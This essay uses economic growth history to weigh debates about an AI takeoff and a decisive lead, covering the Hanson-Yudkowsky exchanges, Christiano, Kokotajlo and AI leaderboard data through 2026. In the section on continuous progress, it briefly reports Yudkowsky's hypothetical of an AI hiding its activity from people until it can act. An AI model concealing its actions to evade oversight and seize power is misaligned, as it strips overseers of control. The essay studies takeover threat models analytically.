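Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong. For most of the past, researchers have only estimates of population, so they assume that people lived near subsistence and calculate output from their numbers. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones based partly on genetics, beginning with about 10,000 people two million years ago. He then fitted a series of phases, each with its own constant growth rate. The May 2000 version gives these results:

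| Phase | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

To allow for fast and slow transitions, Hanson combined an old part of the economy, *x*, with a new part, *y*, as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When *a* is large, the new phase barely affects growth until it has nearly caught up with the old one, and then it takes over quickly. When *a* is close to zero, both phases affect growth for a long time. He estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. When the new phase is a tenth the size of the old, the formula gives it about 0.4% of the weight in the overall growth rate for farming and 45% for industry.

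In Hanson's model, the Industrial Revolution was a gradual transition that reached its midpoint only in 2020. The model treats just a few changes as fundamental, but this is consistent with his earlier argument that big wins are rare, because a phase need not begin with one great invention. Hanson tentatively identified the industrial phase with networks of specialists who share knowledge, and noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Even something that grows this fast can remain too small to affect the total for a long time, as steam did before 1830.

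Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, offers a rival model without phases. If *y* is world output, its growth rate is roughly

s × yᴮ,

with random shocks added. He estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The usual reason for expecting this is that a larger economy has more people to produce ideas, and everyone can use the same idea. Taken literally, the model sends output to infinity, most likely around 2047, so it cannot hold indefinitely. It also fits the Industrial Revolution imperfectly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was increasingly high compared with what the model expected, and growth since 1960 has been slower than predicted.

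Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the early data that might distinguish the two models and finds most of it extremely unreliable. One widely used set of figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* quotes a passage in which they jokingly admit that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

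Roodman uses an error range of plus or minus 75% for the population in AD 1. Suppose the best estimates are 200 million for that year and 400 million for 1,500 years later. If the true starting figure was 50 million, the population doubled every 500 years on average, but if it was 350 million, the population grew at a rate that would take almost 7,800 years to double it. We cannot tell from such figures whether growth before 1500 was steady or already accelerating.

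Modern figures also depend on researchers' choices. DeLong (1998) multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Hanson used the adjusted series, which makes the industrial phase look faster. Roodman left out the adjustment, arguing that goods had also become better and more varied before 1800.

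Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. One commenter on his essay replied that discarding bad data should leave us uncertain rather than favouring growth in phases. A model with several phases also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, yet it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best. In another comment on the essay, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, the chance of output as high as that of 1820 was about 10%, which is mildly surprising but not enough to reject steady acceleration.

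### How long did Britain keep its lead?

Britain gained from industrialising first, though its workers waited a long time for their share. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even as productivity rose. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this mainly to rapid population growth, while Friedrich Engels thought factory owners had taken the gains.

Angus Maddison estimated that British income per person in 1870 was about 30% higher than American income and about 70% higher than French or German income. By 1913 the United States was 8% ahead of Britain, and Germany had reached about three quarters of the British level. Paul Bairoch's figures show Britain's share of world manufacturing output growing from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880, then falling to 14% in 1913, when the American share was 32% and the German share 15%.

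Britain tried to protect its lead by restricting the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of much machinery until 1843. Neither policy worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in an English mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped set up a successful spinning mill in Rhode Island within about a year. Belgium and Germany opened their first steam railways in 1835, only ten years after the Stockton and Darlington line.

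Allen adds that British engineers reduced the country's advantage by improving their machines. Once steam engines needed only a few pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, they became profitable in countries with expensive coal too.

Britain's lead had harsher effects in India, which made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 but less than 3% in 1880, according to Bairoch. Part of that fall reflects growth in other countries, but Indian weavers also lost many customers to cheap machine-made cloth, and after the British gained control of India they kept its tariffs on British cloth low. The United States and Germany set their own tariffs and used them to protect their new industries while catching up.

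## What does this history say about a burst in AI?

Britain's rivals had decades to copy its machines. People who expect a burst of progress in AI disagree about whether the leader's rivals would have even a few months, and about whether the leader would need a single great discovery to get ahead.

### Does feedback make a curve steep?

In late September 1998, after granting that fossils need not show big wins, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect a sudden leap. A self-improving program has positive feedback, which he said "generally turns even a smooth curve steep/flat". He expected the feedback to begin once the program had the ability that people use to design programs. Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, replied that the world had long had positive feedback and that people had long been able to redesign AI programs. He did not think either fact was a reason to expect a break with history.

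Yudkowsky answered by separating three quantities: power (the speed of the hardware), optimization (how fast and compact the code is) and intelligence (the ability to do interesting things with code or invent new technology). On fixed hardware, a program could make its code more efficient, use the savings to become more intelligent, and use that intelligence to optimize its code further. These successive gains could add up to little, which would be a bottleneck, or to a lot, which would be a breakthrough.

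The total gain from self-improvement depends heavily on the strength of the feedback, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first round adds 10 points of ability, and each later round adds a fixed fraction of the previous round's gain. If the fraction is 0.5, the total gain is 20 points. At 0.9 it is 100 points, at 0.99 it is 1,000, and at 1 or more it has no limit. Feedback is positive in all these cases, so its presence alone shows little, as Hanson argued. But Yudkowsky was right that a modest change in its strength can transform the result, though neither man had an estimate of the fraction.

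A week later, Yudkowsky (1998) made a stronger claim in *Fwd: AI big wins*. Hanson had restated the argument as equations in which the rate of improvement depends on the current levels of power, optimization and intelligence, and Yudkowsky accepted this with a minor reservation. He added that for any reasonable function *f*, the equation y′ = f(y), where y′ is the rate at which *y* grows, yields a curve that is "either flat or sharp". A few simple choices of *f*, with *y* starting at 1, show that this is false.

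| Rule | Value of *y* after 10 units of time |
|---|---|
| y′ = 1 (no feedback) | 11 |
| y′ = √y | 36 |
| y′ = y | about 22,000 |
| y′ = y² | infinite after 1 unit |

The second rule has feedback, because *y* grows faster as it gets larger, yet its percentage growth keeps falling. Yudkowsky thought y′ = eʸ was more realistic for a technology that raises the intelligence of its own inventors, and under that rule *y* reaches infinity in a finite time. But he chose it without measuring anything. Inferring a leap from feedback requires evidence about how much each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next.

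### Are brains, farming and industry precedents?

Ten years later the two men debated again on a blog. The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly improves itself. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He wrote that such mutual improvement usually runs out quickly, and that no more than three cases in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

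The closest real case Hanson knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. But the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

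Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor can use what it produces in its next round of work. A better computer mouse does little for the brain of the person designing the next one, whereas a program that rewrites itself is changing its own designer. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart's work as a close precedent, though it leaves open how much each rewrite would achieve.

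They also disagreed about the larger precedents. Hanson treated the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as a series of shifts to faster growth, but he agreed that the winners' shares had differed greatly. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other, while farming and industry left much more room for competitors. He attributed this difference mainly to leaks of information and to shared standards, which make it easier to copy a leader. Other factors he listed increase the winner's share, such as earlier wins that help a competitor win again, or a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices.

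The history of farming and industry only partly supports him. Several peoples in the Middle East took up farming, and Samuel Slater memorized cotton-spinning methods and brought them to Rhode Island. But farmers almost entirely replaced the foragers of Britain, who could in principle have copied them. People can receive leaked information and still not have enough time or resources to use it.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors but objected to extrapolating the growth record. He argued that a trend is only as reliable as the causes behind it. Human engineers had produced all past technological progress, so he expected progress to speed up if minds that ran a million times faster took over their work, though he did not claim to know by how much. The objection is sound, but it supports predicting faster progress, not a single winner, because faster minds could work for several rivals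 at once.

Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. Hanson also saw a 25% to 50% chance that the historical pattern of growth would not continue roughly as before. Both men were mainly considering hand-coded programs and copies of human brains. Developers instead train today's leading systems on very large amounts of data.

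### Continuous progress and cheat codes

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the world gradually, though still quickly by ordinary standards. As a test, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

In discussions with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano gave two general reasons for expecting continuity. Valuable technologies usually take a lot of work, and larger rewards usually attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers could fly first because so few people were competing with them, and their aeroplane needed much more investment before it mattered economically. Christiano therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and expected that version to have large effects already. The obvious counterexample is that humans transformed the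 world and chimpanzees did not. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start.

Yudkowsky replied that a precursor could contain 95% of a technology without having 10% of its effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, added only a little to existing AI methods, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played the board game Go. He also pointed to thresholds. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity would have a reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it could act. Regulation and people's reluctance to use weaker systems might also keep those systems from raising world output much before a stronger one arrived.

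These examples show that smooth technical progress can have sudden effects, as when gradually improving aeroplanes became able to cross the Atlantic, but they don't show how often this happens. In the AI Impacts survey, large and clear jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend. Yudkowsky also asked where one could find an earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. Because he started from a famous winner, his question has the same weakness as a search for causes that starts from a list of bursts.

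Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, described two ways history might work. In the first, somebody repeatedly finds a "cheat code" that makes them emperor until everyone else learns it. In the second, history is like a well-balanced game, where a level 100 player easily beats a level 1 player, but gaining a single level never makes anyone all-powerful. Bensinger thought human history was more like the second. Steam, cotton and the printing press all fit that description.

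He did not think this settled the question for AI, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in the form of humans. He thought that this precedent mattered more than the rarity of such jumps among technologies in general. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, preferred to start from the share of technologies that had made such a jump, using 5% as an illustration. He would raise that figure for a specific reason, such as the new physics behind nuclear weapons, but he saw no equally strong reason for AI.

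Much therefore depends on whether advanced AI is more like an invention or more like the arrival of humans. Humans arrived less suddenly than it sounds, because brains grew over about two million years and toolkits accumulated over hundreds of thousands. Their rivals also could not copy what humans knew. Bensinger himself noted that AI would arrive in a world that already has science and civilisation. He considered this a reason to doubt a takeover, but too weak to make the idea absurd.

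### How a lead could decide the outcome without a leap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for enough technological and other advantages for one party to achieve "complete world domination". Unlike a decisive advantage as defined earlier, it may be the sum of many small leads instead of one large one. A party can also have it without using it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a gradual takeoff could produce such a position. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he improved the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

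1. Once the Industrial Revolution had begun, a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough to dominate everyone else.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and one could exist in AI.
4. A company could keep its lead for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret.

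He then explained that in the fourth step he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 30 ideas nobody else has, and its rivals gain 10 ideas a year. The company is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas put the company less than four months ahead. It would need 300 secret ideas to keep its three-year lead.

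A company that made all its own discoveries could manage this. Kokotajlo compared it to the first of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance may still grow slightly, while the gap in time shrinks a lot.

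Kokotajlo decided that his original argument was wrong, but he did not rule out its conclusion. He thought it would probably still hold if a single company did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also suspected that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, which would help the leader. So the leader's share of the research and its ability to keep secrets may matter more than the size of any one discovery.

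Progress can be continuous and still leave rivals very little time. Astral Codex Ten reports that the researcher Tom Davidson estimated AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. If that share rose in a straight line, a rival six months behind would be at 87% when the leader reached 100%. The gap would be quite different if capability kept doubling.

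If capability doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months is worth a factor of

2^(L/D).

| Length of the lead | Capability doubles every six months | Capability doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 8 |
| Two months | 1.3 | 2 |

A speed-up therefore quadruples the value of a six-month lead. But if the speed-up also cuts the lead to two months, as in Kokotajlo's corrected argument, the leader is only twice as capable as its rival, just as before. All of this can happen without a jump in capability. Whether an eightfold advantage would decide anything depends on what the capability is for, since it would be less threatening in writing adverts than in breaking into computers.

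### Who has led, and for how long?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one measure of AI ability, its Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

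This is strong evidence against a lasting lead among public models, but the count overstates how often one company overtook another. In some of the changes, a company replaced its own model at the top, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini. Globaia, whose website charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies since GPT-4. Many of the gaps in score are also smaller than the measurement error. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released seven weeks later, scores 161.0. The error range for each runs from about 158 to about 170, so nobody can say with confidence which was better.

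The lags behind the leaders are also short. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Globaia also states that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own doubles every four months. At that pace, models four months ahead can complete tasks twice as long, and models seven months ahead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI measured the lags on its own index, not in task length.

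Reasoning models provide the best recent test of whether one large step decides who leads. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. That is a lasting change in the growth rate, and reasoning is a plausible candidate for a big win. However, Epoch AI also estimates that the rate of progress rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and says only that the two roughly coincide.

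OpenAI's reasoning models held the record for about six and a half months, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March 2025. OpenAI took the record back two weeks later with o3. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a method for training reasoning models. So even if one step supplied much of the faster progress, the company that took it first did not gain a lasting lead, because others soon learned to do the same.

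### The jumps of 2026

The top-ranked model has continued to change. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores of 65 for Fable, 62 for Astra and 60 for Carbon.

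Different tests also have different leaders. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. But Mynavi News notes that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which it had switched to another model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on a test of business workflows, compared with Fable's 51.4%.

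Individual scores can still rise suddenly. On one programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and Fable 5.2, released about two months later, scored 69.9%. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable's score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, while GPT-6 Astra had scored 29.8%. A company with a lead that large in every important task might be hard to catch.

But a large jump in a test score can come from a small improvement in the underlying skill. Suppose a robot must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 88% to 96%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 28% to 66%. Nobody has shown that this happened on RoboDojo, but we can't rule it out from the score alone. A jump produced this way would still matter to people who care about the whole task, but it would not be evidence of a single great discovery.

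### What the public rankings may miss

A company does not have to release its best system, and outsiders can score only the systems they can use. Epoch's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system without a score. OpenAI gives its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox web browser, according to PYMNTS.

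The median stay at the top is seven weeks, so a delay of a few months between building a model and releasing it could easily put the wrong company first. A company that followed Hanson's UberTool plan would appear to fall behind while it pulled ahead, though it would give up sales that its rivals could use to buy more computers. Short public leads are therefore good evidence that companies can match what their competitors sell, but weaker evidence about what companies have in private.

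Private use matters most if AI is speeding up AI research. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The rating is OpenAI's own, and it describes what the model can do rather than how much faster research has become. The faster rise of Epoch's index does not settle whether AI is speeding up research either, since a better training method could produce that rise without any help from AI systems doing research.

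In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was strengthening but not yet self-sustaining. In the series Yudkowsky described in 1998, that would mean the fraction is rising but still below 1. If the fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each improvement people make leads to five times as much total progress, although the process would still stop without people.

Stronger feedback does not necessarily lengthen any company's lead. If every leading company has a model that helps its researchers equally, all of them speed up and the gaps in time between them may shrink. A decisive lead is a greater danger if one company gets much stronger feedback than the others and keeps the results to itself. To find out whether this is happening, investigators would need to know when each company first had a given ability in-house and how long its next improvement took with and without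 AI, neither of which they can learn from release dates.
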